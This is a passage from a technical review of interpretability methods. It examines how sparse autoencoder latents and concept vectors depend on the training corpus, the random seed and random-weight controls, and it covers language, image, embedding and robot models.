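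| The network's weights, replaced with random ones | The trained network | Latents and labels look equally good | Text and architecture, not what the network learned |
| The directions or the dictionary, replaced with random ones | The trained dictionary | The random version scores equally well | Unknown, because the test can't detect what training added |

The seed control has to come before the test on a new corpus because it supplies the baseline. Agreement between seeds is also some evidence in itself, because it correlated with recovery of the ground truth in the artificial tests by Choi and colleagues (0.99 for the coefficients). The check with random directions needs no training, so a researcher could run it much earlier.

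If a concept vector changes with the corpus, the researcher can test whether the data or the model is responsible by balancing the companion concepts across the two corpora and computing both vectors again. If the vectors now agree, the mixture of concepts in the data probably caused the difference. If they still differ, the network may represent the concept differently in the two kinds of text, unless the balancing missed a companion concept.

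### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers need a similar control and should run their whole analysis on an untrained network.

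The paper demonstrates this with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on the activations predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. The word "terrible" has a fairly consistent effect on the activations even in a random network, so a probe can detect the word although the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

Bricken and colleagues ran an early version of this control on their one-layer language model. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the same values but destroys what the network learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find sensible labels for them. They concluded that the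 trained network's activations have a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

Larger networks gave a less reassuring result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

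| Version | Weights | Token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, in the same way |
| Partly re-randomised | Random, as above | Trained |
| Initial | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise each time a token appears |

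The SAEs were usually trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama text. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 latents sampled from each SAE, and the labels were scored with the fuzzing test.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the two versions. Heap and colleagues got similar results from a smaller set of SAEs trained on a billion tokens, so a lack of training data probably isn't the explanation. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, which fits the earlier result from a one-layer network.

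The latents themselves differed more than their scores. These are the top examples for three latents from random versions of the largest model:

| Active token | Contexts in the top examples |
|---|---|
| "trainers" | Tennis coaches, medical simulators, sports shoes |
| "Christian" | Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Christian leaders |
| "Stark" | Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark |

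Each latent responds to a token regardless of the token's meaning. In a corpus of children's books, the latent for the token "Christian" would probably get a label about fairy tales, and in a corpus of church newsletters it would get one about religion. A label can therefore change with the corpus even when the network has learned neither concept. This bears on whether a random network could produce the same kind of misleading list, which the BERT study left open.

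To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over tokens. If *q<sub>t</sub>* is the share of its activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t$$

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and good label scores, so their labels described something broader than one word.

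The noise control also had high entropy, but its labels were bad. High entropy alone is therefore not evidence of an abstract concept.

### Why random networks can have readable latents

Text already has a sparse structure, since each position contains one token out of tens of thousands and any particular subject is rare. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks might simply preserve this structure. Suppose that an input is a sparse sum of vectors, *x* = *Dz*, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix *W*. The output is

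$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

Multiplying by *W* changes the directions from *D* to *WD* but leaves the coefficients *z* the same. A latent that is active whenever "Christian" appears could therefore exist before and after the multiplication. Real layers are also nonlinear, and in toy experiments the team found that small random networks could make their inputs look even sparser. They don't claim to know which effect matters more in a transformer.

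Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score can't establish that a latent reflects learned computation, but they reject the conclusion that SAEs learn nothing about trained networks. They also point out that a random network performs a simple computation, because it preserves and perhaps amplifies the structure of its input, and an SAE might describe that computation correctly. On this view, a latent can describe both the text and the network.

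According to an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other researchers accepted the results but thought that the automated labelling system explained part of them. Single-token latents are easy to label, and random excerpts that don't activate the latent, which are normally used, do little to test those labels. A harder test would be to look for excerpts that contain the token but don't activate the latent. There would be many for a latent that responds to "Christian" only in religious contexts, but almost none for a pure token latent.

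Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare the way words are. If so, random weights are a particularly demanding control for language models, because text already contains much of what people would recognise as a concept.

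### Random dictionaries

Randomising the network tests whether the latents depend on what the network learned. Keeping the trained network and randomising the SAE's dictionary instead tests whether the SAE's training found anything in that network. Random directions in BERT produced patterns as often as neurons did, which is a reason to compare trained dictionaries with random ones too.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known random vectors, some of which were much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the vectors, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Good reconstruction was therefore poor evidence that an SAE had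 found the right vectors.

They then trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, mainly using Gemma 2 2B, and restricted the training in three ways:

- **Random decoder:** the dictionary's vectors stay fixed at random values, but the encoder can learn.
- **Nearly random decoder:** each vector can move, but it has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
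- **Random encoder:** the directions that determine when each latent is active stay random, but the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12, with 160 active latents per token. The probing column shows how accurately a classifier could detect a concept using one latent, where guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
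|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder within 0.8 of its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder within 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Decoder within 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The label scores were also similar, averaging 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the nearly random decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't establish that latents are meaningful.

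The baselines generally perform worse than the fully trained SAEs. With three seeds for each SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. No single baseline does well on every metric. Among the baselines, the random decoder comes closest on probing, while the nearly random one does best on causal editing.

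The nearly random decoder is also less random than its name suggests. The team calculates that an arbitrary feature direction has a probability of less than 10<sup>−315</sup> of lying within the region that any of the 73,728 vectors can reach. But a vector can be useful without reaching the feature. If it starts at right angles to the feature and keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, its similarity with the feature can still be as high as

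$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$$

That overlap is substantial, and the encoder can learn exactly when the feature is present, so a good label for such a latent may reflect what the encoder learned. With a random encoder, which rules this out, only about 30 per cent of latents had a label score above 0.7. Some random directions still receive convincing labels, but this is a much weaker result than 0.88 against 0.90.

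The causal editing scores also need careful interpretation. In this test, researchers encode a word such as "Paris" with the SAE and replace some of its latent values with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5.

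On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 for editing, barely better than doing nothing. One SAE with a random decoder explained none of the variance on Llama and was at chance on the probing test, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. Similar scores in these two settings therefore can't show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones. On layer 12 of Gemma, where the test can show a difference, trained SAEs scored 0.72, while entirely random decoders scored between 0.55 and 0.59.

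Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new design, repeating the training with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each test separately.

Their experiments also show how a shared seed can make dictionaries from different corpora look alike. After 10 per cent of training, many decoder vectors still had a similarity of about 0.8 with their starting directions. If two SAEs start from the same weights and train on different corpora, each vector might keep a similarity of 0.85 with its starting direction but otherwise move in unrelated directions in the two SAEs. Its two versions would then have a similarity of 0.85<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.72 and count as a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. A researcher who trains on a new corpus should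 therefore change the seed too, and compare the result with that of changing only the seed.

### Why causal tests don't remove the problem

Changing a latent and observing the network's output seems to avoid the difficulty, because this measures the network's behaviour and doesn't depend on which texts a person happened to read. Bricken and colleagues make a good case for this kind of evidence. An SAE learns only from a layer's activations, without information about how later parts of the network use them, so if increasing a latent for Arabic script makes the network write Arabic, the effect can't be an artefact of the text alone.

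A direction can affect the output without being one of the network's own features, because any direction that overlaps with one the network uses will have some effect. This may be why the nearly random decoders did well at causal editing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so removing one may change nothing because another compensates. Different causal explanations can then fit equally well.

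The size and even the sign of an effect can also depend on the dataset. If *m*(*x*) is some measure of the output for input *x*, and *m*′(*x*) is the same measure after the intervention, researchers usually report the average difference over a chosen set of inputs *S*:

$$\bar\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\big(m'(x)-m(x)\big)$$

Suppose, in an invented example, that a latent makes a model more inclined to believe the claim in a question. A researcher turns it up and measures the change in the log-odds of the answer "yes". For questions that begin "Is it true that", the log-odds rise by 3. For questions that begin "Is it false that", they fall by 2. The average depends on how many questions of each kind the dataset contains:

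| "Is it true that" | "Is it false that" | Average effect on "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | +2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | −1.0 |

A researcher with the balanced dataset would report that the latent makes the model output "yes" slightly more often. This description fits none of the questions, since half of the effects are +3 and half are −2. A larger sample doesn't help, because with 1,000 questions the standard error is about 0.08 and the average of 0.5 would be highly significant. The latent does have a consistent role here, but this description of it is wrong.

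An informal report describes something similar in a real model. Its author tested a steering vector for agreement with gun rights, and on average, agreement rose smoothly as the intervention got stronger. For a significant fraction of individual examples, however, steering had the opposite effect. The author recommends reporting the spread of effects along with the average, and checking how much of the spread a suspected factor explains. In the earlier example, the wording of the question explains all of it. The author also warns that trying many factors until one fits would be a new source of false findings.

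### One latent through every control

In this invented example, a team trains an SAE on web text and labels latent 4117 "apologies". The label has a detection score of 0.88 on new web text. The team wants to use the latent on customer-service chats, so it runs the six controls.

For the last two controls, the team measures how many apologies a latent finds in web text when its threshold is set so that 90 per cent of the excerpts it selects are apologies. The team chooses the best random candidate on one half of the evaluation data and tests it on the other half, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the score.

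| Control | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel with chats | The original label scores 0.71 on chats, where a new reader writes "polite refusals" | A label from a second web sample scores 0.86 on web text |
| New seed | All five new web SAEs have a counterpart, with similarities of 0.91 to 0.95 | The match threshold is 0.7 |
| New corpus and new seeds | None of five chat SAEs has a counterpart, and the highest similarity is 0.66 | 0.91 to 0.95 for a new seed alone |
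| Concept vector for apologies | The web and chat vectors have a similarity of 0.60 | 0.96 for two web samples |
| Random weights | The best latent finds 52% of apologies | Latent 4117 finds 81% |
| Random directions | The best of 16,384 finds 34% | Latent 4117 finds 81% |
| Random decoder | The best latent finds 63% | Latent 4117 finds 81% |

The seed control makes it unlikely that latent 4117 lacks a counterpart in the chat SAEs because of an accident of training. The team finds that each chat SAE has one latent for apologies and another for refusals. In one of these SAEs, the two are at right angles and each has a cosine similarity of 0.66 with latent 4117, so together they account for 0.66<sup>2</sup> + 0.66<sup>2</sup> ≈ 87 per cent of its squared length. Web pages in this corpus usually apologise and refuse in the same sentence ("Sorry, we can't accept returns"), so one merged latent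 gave a sparser code than two, whereas staff in the chats often do one without the other.

The concept vector also changes, so sparse coding isn't the only method affected. When the team balances refusals across the examples with and without an apology, the similarity between the web and chat vectors rises from 0.60 to 0.93, close to the 0.96 for two web samples. The network therefore seems to represent apologies in much the same way in both corpora, and the mixture of concepts in the data explains most of the change.

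The random controls test whether latent 4117 depends on training. The best latent from the random network responds to the word "sorry", even in "a sorry state", and misses sentences such as "We regret the delay". The trained network and the trained dictionary each contribute something beyond this word matching. If the random network's latent had also found 81 per cent of apologies, the team would have had no evidence that latent 4117 depends on anything the network learned.

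Finally, the team sets the latent to zero while the model answers customers. The share of replies containing an apology falls by 20 percentage points for complaints but rises by 4 points for requests that staff have to refuse. Reporting only the average for an equal mixture of the two, a fall of 8 points, would hide this difference.

### What to report about an interpreted feature

Readers can judge a label only if they know what data it was based on and what other choices went into it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four automated label scores on two language models and found that choices in the labelling and scoring process accounted for most of the variation in the scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined a standard set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. The others varied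 more than expected when he repeated them on the same SAE with new seeds. A report therefore needs to include the score, how it was computed, and the seeds used for both the SAE and the evaluation.

For the invented latent, the entries could be:

| What to state | Latent 4117 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Not published by the model's developer |
| Dictionary-training data | 500 million tokens of web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens |
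| Labelling data | 40 excerpts of new web text from the full range of activations, plus 40 from chats |
| Evaluation data | 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts from each corpus, none of them used for labelling |
| Label and scores | "Apologies, often with a refusal"; to be scored again on both corpora, since 0.88 and 0.71 belong to the old label |
| Labelling process | The models that wrote and scored the labels, with their prompts |
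| Seeds | Six SAEs on web text and five on chats, all with different seeds; three repeats of each evaluation |
| Matching rule | Most similar decoder column, with a threshold of 0.7 |
| Reappearance | In all five other web SAEs and none of the chat SAEs |
| Random baselines | 52% for random weights, 34% for random directions and 63% for a random decoder, against 81% |
| Effect of removing it | 20 points fewer apologies for complaints and 4 points more for refused requests |

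## What has been tested in which model families

Most of the evidence on sparse dictionaries comes from text decoders, the language models that write text one token at a time, such as GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. Researchers have trained SAEs on many other kinds of network, but usually to test whether the latents are interpretable, not whether they change with the dataset.

Of twelve studies that trained sparse dictionaries on image, embedding and robot models, only the work on atomic features by Peng and colleagues compares latents from different datasets as a central experiment. At least four others use a second dataset in some way, for example to test a classifier built on the latents. These twelve studies are only a sample, so the proportion across all such studies could be different.

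The table below shows which of the three kinds of dependence each study tested: a change of label, a change of direction or a failure of transfer.

| Family | Network and method | Data | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoders | BERT: neurons and random directions | Questions, Wikipedia, novels | Label | Labels differ between corpora |
| Text decoders | GPT-2 small: SAEs | Four text corpora | Direction | 6–30% of latents match, against 55% between seeds |
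| | Gemma 2: SAE latents | Two text corpora | Label scores only | Similar median scores |
| | Gemma 2: probes and SAE latents | New languages, question types and jailbreaks | Transfer | Probes on raw activations usually do better |
| Convolutional image networks | ResNet18: neurons and concept vectors | ADE20k, Pascal | Label, direction | 69 of 123 neuron labels differ; mean similarity of vectors 0.087 |
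| | ConvNeXt: SAE | Aircraft photographs | None | Partly readable latents |
| Image transformers | CLIP and DINOv2: SAEs | ImageNet, hand-picked pictures | Label, informally | One latent could pass for "Brazil" or "lamps" |
| | Image encoders: classifiers on SAE latents | ImageNet and four variants | Transfer | The paper concludes that the features generalise |
| | CLIP: steering with SAEs | Three collections, then six others | Transfer | Helps on three, harms on three |
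| Text-embedding models | Two models: SAEs | Five text collections | Direction | 26–59% of latents match, with no seed baseline |
| | text-embedding-3-small: SAEs | Astronomy and machine-learning abstracts | Label scores only | Higher scores for astronomy |
| Robot models | OpenVLA: SAE | Ten simulated tasks | None | Readable latents that help to predict failure |

### Image transformers

An image transformer cuts a picture into square patches and produces an activation for each one. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP, an image transformer trained to match pictures with their captions, with DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone. They trained SAEs on both networks using ImageNet photographs and looked at the patches that activated the SAE features most strongly.

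One latent in CLIP's dictionary was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on images of Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another was active on images of accidents, including car crashes, plane crashes and cartoon collisions. The team found no comparable latents for DINOv2 and concluded that networks learn more abstract concepts when trained with captions.

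Both networks processed the same photographs, so Brazil was equally common in the two sets of dictionary-training data. Its frequency therefore can't explain why only one dictionary had a latent for it. Under the frequency argument, the remaining explanation is a difference in how much each use of the latent helps the dictionary. It might help less for DINOv2, for instance, if DINOv2 represents Brazil more weakly.

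The random seed also affects which latents an SAE learns. Choi and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 12,288 latents on a CLIP network and found that only about 4,000 reappeared across seeds with an average similarity above 0.7. The absence of a latent from one DINOv2 dictionary is therefore weak evidence that DINOv2 itself doesn't represent the concept. A more direct check would be to compute a concept vector for Brazil from DINOv2's activations and test it on new pictures.

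The closest DINOv2 latent to a Brazil detector that Stevens and colleagues found was active on the Brazilian pictures, but its top examples in ImageNet were lamps. Someone who had only the Brazilian pictures might have labelled it "Brazil" instead of the "lamps" that ImageNet suggests. Neuron 221 in BERT has the same problem, although the evidence here is only a handful of pictures. The team concluded that the latent doesn't reliably detect Brazilian imagery, which seems right, but "lamps" also describes only the latent's strongest activations.

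Some latents from the ImageNet dictionaries did work on other datasets. When the researchers suppressed a "blue feathers" latent in a picture of a blue jay from a bird dataset, a classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In a picture of a beach, suppressing a "sand" latent changed the predicted labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the labels elsewhere mostly unchanged. The researchers picked these latents by hand, so we can't tell from the examples how often a latent transfers.

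*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tests transfer more systematically, using linear classifiers trained on the SAE latents of ImageNet pictures and tested on new photographs, pencil sketches, artistic renditions and natural images that are unusually hard to classify. The paper concludes that the features generalise, but the classifiers' accuracy doesn't establish that the label given to each latent would still fit the new images. A classifier combines many latents, so it could still recognise a sketched dog if the latent for fur stopped activating and the latents for ears and muzzles remained active.

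### An image dictionary on unfamiliar pictures

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, changed the dictionary-training data. They used SAEs to steer CLIP's activations in the hope of classifying pictures more accurately. For each picture, they multiplied the active coefficients by a factor γ, decoded the result, and added the change to the original activation with strength λ. If *b* is the decoder's offset, which is close to the average training activation, the new activation before a final rescaling is

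$$x' = x + \alpha(x-b) + \alpha(\hat x - x), \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma-1)$$

The middle term exaggerates whatever distinguishes the picture from the average one. The last term adds the SAE's reconstruction error.

The team trained one general SAE on three collections together: CIFAR-100 (small pictures of everyday things), CUB-200 (birds) and Tiny-ImageNet. They applied it to six other collections and compared it with SAEs trained on each of those collections. These are the percentages of pictures that CLIP classified correctly:

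| Collection | No steering | SAE trained on this collection | General SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 27.69 | 18.57 |
| Food | 80.72 | 81.20 | 81.06 |
| Flowers | 63.70 | 64.81 | 64.11 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53 | 80.95 | 79.72 |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 54.80 | 45.78 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61 | 34.65 | 30.76 |

The SAEs trained on matching pictures raised accuracy every time. The general SAE lowered accuracy on three of the six collections, by as much as 6.3 percentage points for aircraft. It also lowered accuracy on birds, from 51.76 to 48.81 per cent, even though its training data included them. CUB-200 is by far the smallest of its three training collections, so by the frequency argument it should have few latents for birds. Its squared error on birds was about 1.9 times the variance of the activations, which is worse than replacing every activation with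 the average.

These results concern reconstruction, not what the latents mean. The individual latents enter the formula only through the reconstruction *x̂*. Two SAEs that had the same offset and reconstructed every picture perfectly would steer CLIP identically, even if they had no latents in common. The experiment therefore can't detect the second kind of dependence unless it also affects reconstruction.

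Reconstruction error is also an imperfect warning that steering will reduce accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues switched off steering for pictures with a high error. For aircraft, this stopped almost all steering and restored the original accuracy. But at one setting for the satellite images, 54 per cent of the pictures passed the check and accuracy still fell to 30.39 per cent, lower than without steering.

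### Convolutional, embedding and robot models

For convolutional networks, the study that labelled neurons from two sets of photographs did test dataset dependence, but it didn't use sparse coding. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied an SAE to a ConvNeXt network trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft, but the network's final training, the SAE's training and the labels all used parts of one collection of 10,000 photographs.

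Several latents corresponded to parts of aircraft, such as cockpits, windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. One responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engines, but its top examples were all Boeing 737s. It is therefore hard to tell from this collection whether the latent represents landing gear or 737s. Testing it on photographs of many other aircraft with similar landing gear would help distinguish the two.

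The SAE explained 99.8 per cent of the variance on held-out photographs, but this does not guarantee that its dictionary was complete. It was trained on 392,000 activations (49 from each of 8,000 pictures), less than a tenth of the smallest training set that Ghosh and colleagues used for language models, where good reconstruction coincided with unstable latents. Training a second SAE on the same aircraft photographs with a different seed would show whether this dictionary has the same problem.

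Peng and colleagues ran a more relevant test on text-embedding models. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues had already trained separate sets of SAEs on vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, one set on 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and the other on 153,000 machine-learning abstracts.

GPT-4o wrote a label for each latent after reading its five top-activating abstracts and some on which it was inactive. A smaller model then used the label to predict whether the latent would be active on other abstracts. The median correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the SAE, but 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. The embedding model was the same, so how interpretable the latents seem depends on the corpus. Astronomy may have more distinct subjects, or its larger number of abstracts may have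 helped.

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studied OpenVLA, one such model, in 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks. About half the attempts succeeded. A classifier on the SAE latents predicted failure about as well (AUC 0.81) as one on the raw activations (AUC 0.80).

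Latent 480 was a particularly strong sign of failure, because 29 of the 30 attempts in which it was most active failed. A second model watched short clips from one task and described the latent as the arm moving towards a coffee pot's handle without holding the pot. In another task, the researchers saw the robot touch a pot but fail to move it. A broader label, such as "stuck near the target", might fit both. The second model wrote its descriptions separately for each task, so a natural next step would be to score the description from one task on clips from the other.

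The mixture of tasks also affects which latents are associated with failure. Only 12 per cent of attempts to put two pots on the stove succeeded, so a latent that merely recognised that scene would also appear to predict failure. Rogers and colleagues mention earlier work by Swann and colleagues that comes closer to testing transfer, because it distinguished latents specific to single episodes from latents for general motions or meanings.

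### Latents shared between language models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) looked for similarities between the features of pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models. If two networks learned the same features, this might suggest that the features don't depend much on the data or the method.

Because different networks have unrelated coordinates, the team ran the same text through both and paired each latent with the latent in the other network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or spaces, shared no keyword among their top tokens, or reused a latent. About 20 per cent of the pairs typically remained.

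They then tested whether the remaining latents were arranged in similar ways. Their main score, SVCCA, reduces each set of decoder columns to its principal directions, finds the linear combinations in the two sets that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages those correlations. They also used RSA, with distances between latents instead of between inputs.

SVCCA similarity between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. RSA similarity was 0.195, with random pairings close to zero. Latents about some subjects matched especially well. Between two Pythia models, 24 pairs of latents about emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Latents about countries scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but only 0.39 between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, which was not significantly better than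 random pairing (*p* = 0.07).

The scores cover only the minority of latents that passed the filters, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that many others have no counterpart. The pairing also used little text. For the Pythia models, it used 30,000 tokens, so a latent that is active once in 10,000 tokens would be active about three times. The team reports that changing the text or the number of tokens used for pairing didn't drastically change the results. This is a useful check on the pairing, but it used the same dictionaries throughout.

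The scores seem to depend heavily on how well the SAEs are trained. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia-70m network with different seeds, using 100 million tokens, had an average score of 0.376 for the same layer. This is well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma networks with better-trained SAEs. A low score may therefore reflect a poor dictionary, so the scores aren't a reliable measure of how similar two networks are.

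### Shared text and shared computation

Latents from two networks can correlate because the networks process text in the same way, or just because they received the same text. For example, if two random networks each have a latent for the token "Christian", the two latents correlate perfectly.

Even the arrangement of the latents can match. Let *u* and *v* be the vectors for two words, and let each network multiply them by its own random matrix *W* with *d* rows. If the entries of *W* are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/*d*, then on average

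$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Wu)\cdot(Wv)\big] = u\cdot v$$

Both networks thus roughly preserve the angles between words. If they start from similar word vectors, they will end up with similar arrangements.

Lan and colleagues tested this idea by comparing SAEs on a trained Pythia-70m with SAEs on a version in which they had randomised all weights except the token embeddings. They found very little similarity and concluded that their method detects more than the sparsity of text. The result is evidence against the simplest explanation, but the control was not very sensitive. Only 1 per cent of pairs passed the filters, and with SAEs trained this little, only 2 to 4 per cent passed even between trained networks.

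Randomising the weights also removes both the network's computation and everything it learned from its pretraining data. Two networks trained on the same web pages may both place "March" near "April" because the words occur in similar sentences. This similarity is real and learned, but a network trained on text without calendars might not share it. The Pythia models and the main SAEs for them were all trained on The Pile.

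Comparing networks with different pretraining data would separate these explanations better. *Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, a student project from 2023, compared Pythia models trained on The Pile with ones trained on a deduplicated version. In the first layer, the similarity between a latent and its closest match in the other model averaged about 0.4, against a baseline of about 0.15. But removing duplicates hardly changes the subjects in a corpus. The project also compared decoder columns directly, so the low similarity could reflect unrelated coordinates instead of different features.

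Another approach is to train an SAE to find what two networks share. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) aligns DINOv2 with a text encoder using part of LAION, a collection of captioned pictures. The aligned system classified ImageNet pictures by their class names about as accurately as an earlier system that used a non-sparse projection, so the alignment works beyond the data used to train it. This result is not evidence that the two networks learned the same features independently, because the training was designed to align them.

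### From separate cases to a general claim

The clearest cases of dataset dependence, in BERT, ResNet18 and GPT-2 small, differ in architecture, data and method at once. They can still show that dataset dependence can occur without sparse coding, since one sound example is enough. But they cannot show which method depends more on the data, because any of the three differences could cause a gap between the results.

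Comparisons are more informative when they change only one of three things: the corpus, the network or the method. The GPT-2 small experiment changed only the corpus. The probing studies on Gemma 2 changed the method and kept the same network and tasks. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) changed only the network, training the same type of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and two other image transformers, always with ImageNet.

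CLIP and DINOv2 differ in both training objective and pretraining data, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. *From What to How* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison. It trains SAEs with 30,000 latents on ImageNet for each of four CLIP models that have the same architecture but different pretraining data. Differences between these SAEs' dictionaries that are larger than those between random seeds would point to the pretraining data.

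A footnote in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) suggests that pretraining data can affect how interpretable SAE features are. SAEs gave interpretable features for CLIP models trained on CC12M, a large web collection, but poorly interpretable ones for CLIP models trained with ImageNet captions. Perhaps the ImageNet-caption models had learned less, which would leave fewer features for even a perfect SAE to recover.

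Choi and colleagues come closest to a common protocol across model families. They applied seven sparse methods to CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which all have 768-dimensional activations, using the same dictionary sizes and three seeds each. Changing only the method could change what a latent represented. For example, one ReLU latent for beer bottles in CLIP corresponded to five ConSDL latents for things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. But they used only one image dataset and one text dataset, and tested only sparse methods.

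The smallest study that would fill this gap needs two networks, two datasets for each, and one method besides sparse coding. GPT-2 small and CLIP would do, with SAEs and concept vectors as the methods. Two seeds per dataset would require eight SAEs in total. For the concept vectors, researchers could label the same 50 concepts in both datasets and compute each vector twice per dataset, from separate halves of the examples. The same rule should apply to both methods, such as a similarity of at least 0.7. If *A* is the share of latents or concept vectors that match, the loss due to the dataset is

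$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{between datasets}}}{A_{\text{within a dataset}}}$$

For OpenWebText and TinyStories, the existing GPT-2 figures give a loss of 1 − 15.5/55.3 ≈ 0.72. If concept vectors lost about as much in both networks, sparse coding would probably not be the main cause. If they lost only 0.1, how SAEs learn their dictionaries would be the likelier explanation. Different results in the two networks would be a reason not to generalize. The researchers could also use the same material to test labels and transfer, by labelling a sample of latents and neurons from each dataset and scoring every label on both datasets.

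A protein model would be a difficult third case because its inputs are chains of amino acids, which people can't interpret by looking at them as they can a sentence or a photograph. Labels therefore have to come from databases of known proteins, and changing the database could change a label even if the proteins stayed the same.

None of these studies used a frontier model of 2026. The most capable model they studied is Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024, and its SAEs were all trained on one mixture of text. Only the developer of a closed model has the internal activations needed to test dataset dependence. Embedding services are an exception because the vectors they sell are the activations to be studied, so outsiders could run the eight-SAE design on a current commercial embedding model. For a large language model, researchers would also need to measure the seed baseline again, because it was lower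 for Llama 3 8B than for Pythia-160M. Using a small network's baseline could make the effect of a new corpus on a large network look bigger than it is.
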